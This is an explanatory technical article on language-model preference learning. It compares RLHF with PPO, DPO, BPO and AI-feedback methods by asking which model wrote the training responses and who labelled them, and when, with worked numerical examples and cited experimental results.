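# Sorting preference learning methods by where responses and labels come from

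## How language models learn from preferences

Preference learning methods train a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use them late in training to shape qualities that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as helpfulness or tone. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous through ChatGPT. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler alternative, known as DPO. Methods differ in which model wrote the responses, who or what judged them, and when. Researchers describe these differences with words such as "online" and "on-policy", but they don't all use the words to mean the same thing.

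A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces another text, the response, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Preference learning borrows the term "policy" from reinforcement learning, where it means the rule by which an agent chooses what to do. Here, the policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

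After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model to imitate example responses. But imitation raises the probability of particular texts without showing the model what to avoid or which of two passable answers is better.

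That comparison comes from a preference pair, which consists of one prompt, two responses and a label that marks the preferred one. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for places to visit in Paris. One response recommends Notre-Dame, and the other advises the user to skip Paris and travel in the French countryside. If the labeller, which may be a person or another model, picks the Notre-Dame response, it becomes $y_w$ (the winner) and the countryside response becomes $y_l$ (the loser).

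### The preference model and the objective

To learn from many such choices, most methods assume that each response has a hidden score and that labellers tend to pick the response with the higher one. The standard form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ given the prompt $x$. The score $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the Notre-Dame response has a reward of 2.0 and the countryside response has 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the model predicts that labellers choose the Notre-Dame response about 82% of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change it. DPO relies on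 this property.

The Bradley-Terry model is an approximation. It allows for noisy labellers, but not for labellers who consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can produce such a cycle.

Given a reward, the training objective is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

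The first term is the average reward over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses that the policy produces. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a fixed starting model that is usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved, as the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy produces. It equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The penalty is the divergence multiplied by $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference policy.

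The penalty is there because the reward is usually an estimate. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

### Training against a reward model with PPO

Reward-model methods reach this objective in stages. In the usual recipe the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt, and people choose between them. Developers then fit a reward model $r_\phi$ to the choices. This is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of a next token. Its loss on each pair is

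$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

which is small when the reward model puts the winner well above the loser. Scores of 2.0 for Notre-Dame and 0.5 for the countryside give a loss of about 0.20. The same scores the wrong way round give 1.70.

The next stage trains the policy on the reward model's scores. Ordinary gradient descent cannot do this directly, because a response is a string of discrete tokens and no gradient passes back through the act of sampling them. Reinforcement learning estimates the gradient instead. The most common algorithm for the job has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), and one round of it runs roughly as follows:

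1. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each response, and the training code subtracts $\beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the response's share of the KL penalty.
3. A further network, the value function, estimates what score to expect, so that the update depends on whether a response did better or worse than expected.
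4. The update makes the better-than-expected responses more probable and the others less so. PPO limits how far the policy can usefully move on one batch.

The updated policy then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats. No person labels anything during these rounds. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template for RLHF, used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and then 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The reward model produced every score during reinforcement learning.

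PPO's drawback is its complexity. A typical setup holds a policy, a reference policy, a reward model and a value function in memory and has to generate text throughout training.

### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Lambert sets out the algebra in full. Flipping the sign, dividing by $\beta$ and collecting terms turns the objective into a single KL divergence between the policy and another distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy must be that other distribution:

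$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over every possible response to the prompt.

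Suppose the two Paris responses were the only possible ones, with rewards of 2.0 for Notre-Dame and 0.5 for the countryside as before, and the reference policy gave them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives Notre-Dame a probability of about 0.66. With $\beta = 10$, that probability rises only to 0.33, and with $\beta = 0.25$ it rises above 0.99.

For a real language model the formula is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ runs over an astronomical number of responses. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

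$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The next step is the one at which the reward model disappears. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it appears in both rewards and cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

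The right-hand side no longer contains $r$. In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio is $\log(0.658/0.30) \approx 0.785$ for Notre-Dame and $\log(0.342/0.70) \approx -0.715$ for the countryside. Each is lower than the original reward by $\log Z(x) \approx 1.215$, so their difference, 1.5, equals the reward gap.

What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Write $s_\theta(x,y)$ for the policy's implicit reward, $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The DPO loss is then:

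$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

DPO's loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with $s_\theta$ in place of the score $r_\phi$. DPO therefore still fits a reward, but the policy encodes it, so no separate reward network is necessary. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function has an equivalent of the same form as $s_\theta$ that predicts the same choices and has the same best policy.

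Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and makes a larger change for pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. In the DPO paper's experiments, the language model could degenerate without this weighting. Other direct methods, such as IPO and SLiC, also train the policy directly from preference pairs and differ mainly in their loss functions.

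The two routes differ in where responses can come from. The original objective averages over $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$, so the responses must come from the policy in training, and PPO keeps sampling from it. The DPO loss averages over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled pairs. The only property of a response that enters the loss is its probability under $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which one can compute for any text, so a person or an unrelated model can write the responses.

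In their outline of direct preference optimization, Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from the reference policy. They add that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets. If the model that produced a dataset's responses is unavailable, they build a stand-in reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. A developer could also sample new pairs from the current policy before every update, have them labelled and apply the same loss.

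### What the words meant in reinforcement learning

The vocabulary for these choices comes from the older setting of standard reinforcement learning, where an agent, such as the controller of a robot arm, interacts with an environment. The agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. It then learns from a record of these interactions.

Learning is on-policy if the policy being improved took the recorded actions, and off-policy if another policy took them, such as a human operator or an earlier version of the controller. Off-policy learning has to account for the difference between the two policies, for instance by giving more weight to actions that the policy being improved would take more often than the recorded one did.

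Online and offline concern access to the environment. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the offline problem as learning from a static dataset with no further interaction: the policy meets the environment only after training is over. An online learner can keep acting and collecting new experience. They compare three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Whose behaviour the data records | New data during training |
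|---|---|---|
| Classic online learning | The current policy | Yes |
| Classic off-policy learning | The current policy and its earlier versions, pooled in a buffer | Yes |
| Offline learning | Some other policy, possibly unknown | No |

The middle row shows that off-policy learning can happen online. A learner with a buffer of old experience is off-policy, but it continues to act in the environment. In practice, offline training is also off-policy. Even if the starting policy collected the whole dataset, the first update changes that policy, so later updates use data from an older version.

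A learner can make many more mistakes when it cannot interact with its environment. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that is trained to copy the correct action in every recorded state and errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data. Over a task of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$, because one error can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more errors. If the learner can instead visit new states under its own policy and obtain the correct actions for them, the bound improves to $H\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound falls from 100 mistakes to one, ignoring constants. This improvement requires both new behaviour and new labels for that behaviour. It does not carry over directly to preference learning, which usually treats a whole response as one action, so $H$ is 1 unless each token counts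 as a step.

It is less obvious what counts as the environment for a language model than for a robot arm. Lambert lists how RLHF differs from the standard reinforcement learning setup: prompts come from a dataset, the response does not determine the next prompt, and a learned model supplies the reward. This leaves the environment only two jobs, supplying prompts and judging responses. Lambert treats the reward model as the judge. Guo and colleagues also accept people or other language models, as long as the judge can assess new responses during training. Writing about dialogue systems in 2020, Levine and colleagues had in mind live conversations with people, which they considered too expensive to collect at the necessary scale.

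Suppose that during PPO the policy gives a new answer to the Paris prompt, recommending Montmartre, and the reward model scores it 1.3. No person has read the answer. If the environment is whatever returns the score, the learner has just interacted with it and will do so thousands more times. But all interaction ended before the first policy update if we define the environment as the people whose choices trained the reward model.

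## Who writes the responses

The policy being trained clearly wrote the Montmartre answer, using the weights it had at that moment, although people can disagree about who judges it. In much preference data, the responses come from another source. The source matters because a labeller can only compare responses that already exist.

Let $\pi_{\theta_t}$ be the policy after $t$ updates, and let $\rho(\cdot \mid x)$ be the distribution from which the responses in the next update come. There are four cases:

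| Response source | Sampling distribution | Relation to the policy at step $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Stays fixed while $\pi_{\theta_t}$ moves; usually the same as $\pi_{\theta_0}$ |
| Current policy | $\rho = \pi_{\theta_t}$ | Identical |
| Earlier copy of the policy | $\rho = \pi_{\theta_{t-k}}$, with $0 < k < t$ | $k$ updates behind |
| Other policy | None of the above | A different model or a person, often with unknown probabilities |

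Training usually starts from the reference policy, so the current policy is identical to it at step 0. A copy of the policy from a few updates earlier writes nearly the same responses as the current policy, and the term "fresh responses" covers responses from both. "A few" has no exact limit because it depends on how far each update moves the policy.

The category depends on the training run as well as the data. If a developer samples pairs from an SFT model and then trains that model on them with DPO, the pairs come from the reference policy. If someone else downloads the same pairs to train an unrelated model, they come from another policy, as is almost always the case with large public datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of human preference labels, uses responses from 17 models, with two different models answering each prompt.

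### A prompt with three possible responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and training has moved the policy from A towards C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Current policy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Two independent samples from the reference policy include C with probability $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, and two from the current policy include it with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. Some of these pairs contain C twice, which gives the labeller nothing to compare. The probability that exactly one response is C is 0.18 for the reference policy and 0.50 for the current policy. Although C now makes up half of the current policy's responses, fewer than one in five reference pairs would let the labeller judge whether it is better than an alternative.

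A developer who has only reference samples can try to correct for this with importance weighting, which multiplies each sample's contribution by $w(y) = \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The weights are 1/3 for A, 1 for B and 5 for C. Weighted averages then aim at the right value, but they lean heavily on the few samples of C. The effective sample size estimates the cost:

$$\frac{N_{\mathrm{eff}}}{N} \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w(y)^2\big]} = \frac{1}{0.6 \times (1/3)^2 + 0.3 \times 1^2 + 0.1 \times 5^2} \approx 0.35$$

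A thousand reference samples are therefore equivalent to about 350 samples from the current policy. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with delayed samples, explains that the noise in a weighted gradient decreases as the effective, rather than actual, number of samples increases.

The 35% is a rule of thumb. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) retraces the formula's derivation and notes that its originators could not guarantee that the terms they dropped were small. The formula also uses only the weights, but the actual loss of precision depends on the quantity being estimated. With many samples, the reweighted estimate of C's probability is as precise as a direct estimate from 35% as many samples, but for B's probability the figure is 56%.

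Data from a copy partway through training, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, would keep an effective sample size of 81%. If the data came from a model that never writes C, no weighting could help, because there would be no samples of C to weight. Standard DPO applies no such weights and uses the pairs in the proportions found in the dataset.

### The gap at the start and the gap that grows

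Guo and colleagues distinguish two distribution shifts between the data and the policy. An initial shift exists if the data's source differs from the starting model, so that $\rho \neq \pi_{\theta_0}$. A gradual shift develops as training moves the policy away from its starting point, so that $\pi_{\theta_0} \neq \pi_{\theta_t}$. In the three-response example, the reference policy generated the data, so there is no initial shift and the whole change from A towards C is gradual shift. Training on HelpSteer3-Preference normally involves both shifts, while sampling from the current policy before every update avoids both.

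To check that an initial shift exists in practice, Guo and colleagues took pairs of summaries written by GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, with one summary preferred over the other for each prompt. They had PaLM 2-S, a later Google model, write a third summary for each prompt and calculated the log-probability of all three under GPT-2 Large. GPT-2 Large assigned much lower probability to the PaLM 2-S summaries than to either of its own.

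This comparison covers one task and one pair of models from different generations. Log-probability also falls as a text gets longer, so a difference in length could account for part of the gap. A low likelihood also doesn't reliably identify a different author. In the three-response example, a model that always answered A would produce only responses with a reference probability of 0.6, which is higher than the average of 0.46 for the reference policy's own samples.

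If the reference policy wrote the data, as the DPO paper's outline assumes, there is no initial shift between the data and the starting model. When the model that wrote the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues build a stand-in by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which reduces the initial shift by bringing the starting model closer to the data. Guo and colleagues point out that the gradual shift during training remains.

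The DPO loss can be minimized without this preliminary step. But if the reference policy generates responses quite different from those in the dataset, the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy near text for which the preference data is informative.

However, fine-tuning on winners doesn't exactly reproduce the missing model. Suppose that model had the reference probabilities from the example, 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, and that labellers always preferred C to B and B to A. The winner would be A in 36% of pairs, B in 45% and C in 19%. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would have those probabilities, so it would already reflect some of the labellers' preference before DPO training began.

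### The reference policy as anchor and as source

In the DPO paper's outline, the reference policy writes the responses. It is also the anchor, meaning that the loss measures departures from its probabilities $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The anchor need not be the source of the responses; in PPO, the reference policy is the anchor, but the current policy writes the responses.

The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, so changing the anchor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ changes the target of training, even with unlimited data. Changing the source of the responses affects which responses have labels, but not the target.

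In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the anchor should be whichever model wrote the data. Their method divides training into collection rounds. At the start of each round, a copy of the policy writes new response pairs for labelling and becomes the anchor until the next round. The number of updates between rounds is the refresh interval.

They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to give helpful answers (Anthropic Helpfulness), with the same total number of labels in every run. The scores below are win rates, the percentage of cases in which a reward model scored the policy's response above a human-written one:

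| Method | Anchor | Collection rounds | TL;DR | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | SFT model | 1 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| BPO | Model that wrote the data | 2 | 80.2 | 89.1 |
| DPO | SFT model | One per update | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| BPO | Model that wrote the data | One per update | 89.5 | 93.5 |

One extra collection round added 8.2 percentage points on TL;DR (72.0% to 80.2%) and 6.9 on Helpfulness (82.2% to 89.1%). In this comparison, a newer copy wrote half of the responses and the anchor also moved. The two runs with a collection round before every update differ only in the anchor, and moving it added 12.3 percentage points on TL;DR and 2.9 on Helpfulness.

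To test whether the gain came from having a better model as the anchor, regardless of who wrote the data, Xu and colleagues gave DPO a fixed anchor that they had already trained with BPO. DPO still did worse than BPO.

Another possible explanation is the moving anchor, which weakens the total penalty for leaving the SFT model. If each round reached its optimum, two rounds would multiply the original probabilities by $\exp(2r/\beta)$, as a single round would with half the $\beta$. In the Paris example with $\beta = 1$, the first round raises the probability of Notre-Dame from 0.30 to 0.66, and the second raises it to 0.90. Xu and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 for every method, so their results don't show how well DPO would have done with a fixed anchor and a weaker penalty.

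BPO was also unstable when the anchor moved before every update. The policy and the anchor are then identical at the start of each update, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss weights every pair equally. Rafailov and colleagues had found that a model could degenerate without DPO's weighting of pairs, which may be the same problem. Xu and colleagues stabilised training by learning five sets of LoRA weights (small add-on matrices that modify a model) and merging them. They did the same for the DPO runs. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the win rates measure agreement with that model and only indirectly measure what people would prefer.

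### Mixed, edited and selected responses

The two responses in a pair can come from different sources. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) sampled eight responses from an SFT model, kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and paired it with the preferred response from an existing dataset. The reward model then labeled one of the two as preferred. It is simplest to record a source for each response instead of each pair.

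Experiments have given conflicting results on whether mixing response sources helps. *AIR* (2025) reports the best results when each pair contained one response from the starting SFT model and one from an external model, whereas *3D-Properties* (2024) reports the best results when the policy had written both responses.

One danger of mixed authorship is that the label can reveal who wrote the response. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) built pairs in which Google's Gemma 2 always wrote the winner and a weaker Mistral model always wrote the loser. The winners differed in style, for example by containing more emojis, and these differences showed up in the trained models' output.

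Human edits create a pair whose two responses depend on each other. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing assistant whose users correct its drafts. The draft follows $y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$ and the edited version follows $y' \sim q(\cdot \mid x, y)$, where $q$ describes what a user does with a given draft. The edited version counts as another policy's response, but its distribution depends on the draft. If users in the three-response example turned half of all A drafts into C and left all other drafts unchanged, C would appear in 40% of draft-and-edit pairs, compared with 19% of independent pairs. Developers also combine edits with ordinary comparisons. For the vision models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators chose between responses from a pool of models and could then correct the one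 they preferred.

A small correction can make a response much less probable under the model that wrote the draft. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, studied this by using OpenAI's GPT-4V to edit another model's image descriptions. They define a response as on-policy if its probability under the reference policy exceeds a small threshold, regardless of its source. They also argue that DPO can never learn a preferred response whose reference probability approaches zero, because the KL divergence would become infinite.

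The argument about infinity is too strong. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.37, has a total probability of about $e^{-100}$ even under the model that wrote it. A policy that raised the probability of such a response to 1% would add only about 0.95 to the divergence, a penalty of less than 0.1 units of reward at $\beta = 0.1$. Such low probabilities are also a problem for the threshold, since a model's own long responses can fall below it.

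Yang and colleagues have a better argument about DPO's weighting. Suppose training raises the probability of a preferred response from $e^{-100}$ to $e^{-50}$ and leaves that of the rejected one unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap in implicit reward is then 5, and the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to below 0.01. DPO nearly stops learning from the pair, although the policy will still almost never write the preferred response. Their remedy resembles the DPO paper's. They fine-tune on the revised responses and the dataset's correct descriptions, then use the result as the reference policy, which makes the revisions more probable without changing who wrote them.

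The reference policy can also write responses to a different prompt from the one in the training data. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model describe an image together with an enlarged crop of its most important part, under a special instruction. That description becomes the preferred response, and the model's description of the image with the same part obscured becomes the rejected one. The paper calls these pairs on-policy by definition, since the same model wrote both responses. But each response follows $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x')$, where $x'$ is an altered version of the original image and prompt $x$, so it may not be typical of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$.

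Selection has a similar effect. In the three-response example, the reference policy produces C in only 10% of draws. If C is the best response, drawing eight responses and keeping the best yields C 57% of the time. The RSO method goes further and filters samples so that they approximate draws from an estimate of the best policy. In such cases, a full description of the data includes both who wrote the responses and how they were selected.

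### Delayed updates and differences in software

PPO often makes several updates on one batch of responses, as does GRPO, a related algorithm that replaces the value function with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. Only the first update uses responses written by the current policy. By the fourth, the responses come from a version three updates old. Both algorithms account for this by using the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled, and the responses still count as fresh. In asynchronous systems, which keep generating text while training continues, the delay between generating a response and training on it can be long enough that the response no longer counts as fresh.

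The same weights can define two slightly different distributions. Large training systems usually sample text with one program, built for speed, and calculate gradients with another. The programs round and add numbers in different ways, so they assign different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a maths solution by Qwen3-8B. After the words "The problem states", the sampling program's most probable next token was "that", while the training program's was a colon followed by a line break.

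To test whether such differences matter, the researchers built a sampling program that matched the training program bit for bit. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems with only one update per batch, which removed any delay. With the standard sampling program, the average reward in training began to fall after step 280, from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matching program, it rose to 0.753. The training used automatically checked answers instead of preferences, but PPO with a reward model can also use separate programs for sampling and training.

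The model in that run was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain that the mismatch affects these models most because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different subnetworks. They describe the responses as nominally on-policy but actually off-policy. For sorting methods, it is more useful to keep the current policy as the source, since the weights are the same, and to report the numerical difference separately.

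Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show how to separate it exactly. Let $p_\theta$ be the training program's probability for a token under the present weights, $p_{\mathrm{old}}$ the training program's probability under the weights that wrote the response, and $q$ the sampling program's probability. Then

$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\mathrm{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

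If the three probabilities are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.24, the total difference in log probability is 0.22, of which 0.18 comes from lag and 0.04 from software. Matching the two programs removes only the software part. *Router Drift Control* (2026) notes that the lag from successive updates or asynchronous sampling remains.

Li and colleagues found that the numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant during training, while the lag grew as the policy changed. In one run, the sampling program kept the initial weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the effective sample size had fallen below half by step 11.

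## Who labels the responses, and when

A response can only affect preference training once it has a label. The Montmartre answer, for example, got its score from a reward model that had finished training before the answer existed. A description of a training run therefore has to include where the responses came from, who or what labelled them, and when.

Six kinds of labeller are in use:

| Labeller | How it produces a label | Main limit |
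|---|---|---|
| People | They read the responses and choose | Cost and speed |
| Fixed reward model | A network fitted once to earlier labels scores each response | Learns nothing more about the judge |
| Retrained reward model | Developers refit the scoring model while the policy trains | Only as informative as the labels in the refit |
| Language-model judge | A general-purpose model compares or rates responses under written instructions | Imperfect agreement with people |
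| The policy itself | The model in training, or a frozen copy of it, judges its own responses | Can't be larger than the policy |
| Automatic check | A program compares the response with a known answer or runs tests on it | Needs a task with checkable answers |

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with labels from a language-model judge instead of humans. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) give the judge a text, two candidate responses and instructions, then read off the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as its next token. These probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, serve as a soft label. The order of the responses can affect the result, especially with small judges, so they run every comparison in both orders and average the two results.

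Labelling can happen before training, between rounds of training, or at each training step. In ordinary DPO, all the labels are collected before training begins. When labelling happens between rounds, training pauses while the latest policy writes a large batch of responses and the labeller judges them. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses this arrangement because updating a language model after every comparison would take a lot of compute. In PPO, for example, a reward model scores the batch of responses at each step.

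One run can have several labellers working at different times, as standard RLHF does with people and then a fixed reward model.

### New judgements and extrapolated scores

The original judge is the person, group or AI model whose preferences the developers want the policy to follow. $P^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that this judge prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ for prompt $x$. Each time the judge compares two responses and picks one, the choice is a new sample from that distribution. A fixed reward model instead returns a score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ depends on an earlier set of labels. Scoring more responses with this model adds no information about the judge.

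In the Paris example, a reward model could fit the labellers' choice of the Notre-Dame answer by giving high scores to any answer that names a sight in Paris. It would then score the Montmartre answer highly, and probably also an answer that recommends a nonexistent beach at Montmartre. A person would reject the beach answer, but if no person reads it, PPO will make it more probable. Extrapolated scores are often right, so they can still improve a policy, but there is no way to tell from the training run when they are wrong.

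A language-model judge supplies new judgements if the developers want the policy to follow that judge, but its comparisons are substitutes for human judgements if they want the policy to follow people. An automatic check applies the same rule to every response, so it doesn't extrapolate, although the rule may capture only part of what the developers care about.

How well a model can substitute for human labelers varies with its size. Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on pairs of summaries where people had a confident preference. The Large version agreed with the human choice 78.0% of the time, Small 73.8% and Extra-Small 62.7%. People agreed with one another on 73–77% of pairs from the same source.

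The form of the question also affects how often a judge agrees with people. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared asking the same judge for a numerical score with asking it to choose between two responses. GPT-4's scores matched human preferences about harmlessness 79.1% of the time, while its direct choices matched 55.6% of the time. On summaries the gap was much smaller, with 76.1% for scores and 72.9% for choices.

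### The reward model's own distribution shift

A reward model usually learns from responses that the SFT model or some other policy wrote, and then scores responses from the current policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the consequence formally. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi)$ be the reward model's average loss on labelled pairs that a policy $\pi$ wrote. Let $\phi_0$ minimise this loss on pairs from the reference policy, and $\phi_t$ on pairs from the current policy. Then

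$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_{\theta_t}}(\phi_0) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_{\theta_t}}(\phi_t)$$

The two sides are certain to be equal only when the current policy is the reference policy, which is normally true only at the first update. Collecting more labels on the old responses doesn't necessarily make the two sides equal.

The earlier prompt with three possible responses shows why. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the current policy gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose that their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, that they are one, two and four sentences long, and that the reward model can only multiply length by a weight. Most of the informative pairs from the reference policy compare A with B, and B, the longer response, is better. With unlimited labels, the fitted weight is about $+0.13$, so training pushes the policy towards C, the longest response. On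 pairs from the current policy, where B often meets C, the best weight is about $-0.14$, so labels from the same people with the same preferences would teach the reward model to penalise length.

A real reward model is far more flexible. One that could represent the true reward exactly would avoid the problem if it had unlimited labels on every kind of response. In practice, labels are limited, and few are for responses that the SFT model rarely writes.

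Ackermann and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new labels. They refit the reward model on the old pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by

$$w(y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi_{\theta_t}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\theta_t}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

In the example, the weights are 1/3 for pairs of A and B, 5/3 for A and C, and 5 for B and C. With unlimited data, weighting gives the correct $-0.14$. With limited data, the estimate becomes noisy because a pair's weight is the product of its two responses' ratios. The effective sample size falls from 35% for single responses to about 12% for pairs.

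They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a larger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for people. A one-billion-parameter policy beat the dataset's reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three rounds with refitted reward models. The method also moves the anchor of the KL penalty to the latest policy in each round. In a separate comparison with one run per method, PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the moving anchor 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. Moving the anchor without refitting the reward model therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain.

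The weights were also close to 1, because the researchers raised each ratio to the power 0.001 to control noise. This turns even a ratio of $e^{-100}$ into a weight of about 0.9. The experiment is better evidence that training in stages helps than that reweighting can replace new judgements.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) similarly adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO. "Retrained reward model" can thus mean a model trained with new judgements or one trained differently on old judgements.

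### Retraining on new human labels

The direct remedy is to show the latest policy's responses to people and retrain the reward model on their choices. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this. Crowdworkers held conversations with the company's models and chose between two responses at each turn. About once a week, the team updated the reward models and policies with the new labels and gave the crowdworkers the new policies to talk to.

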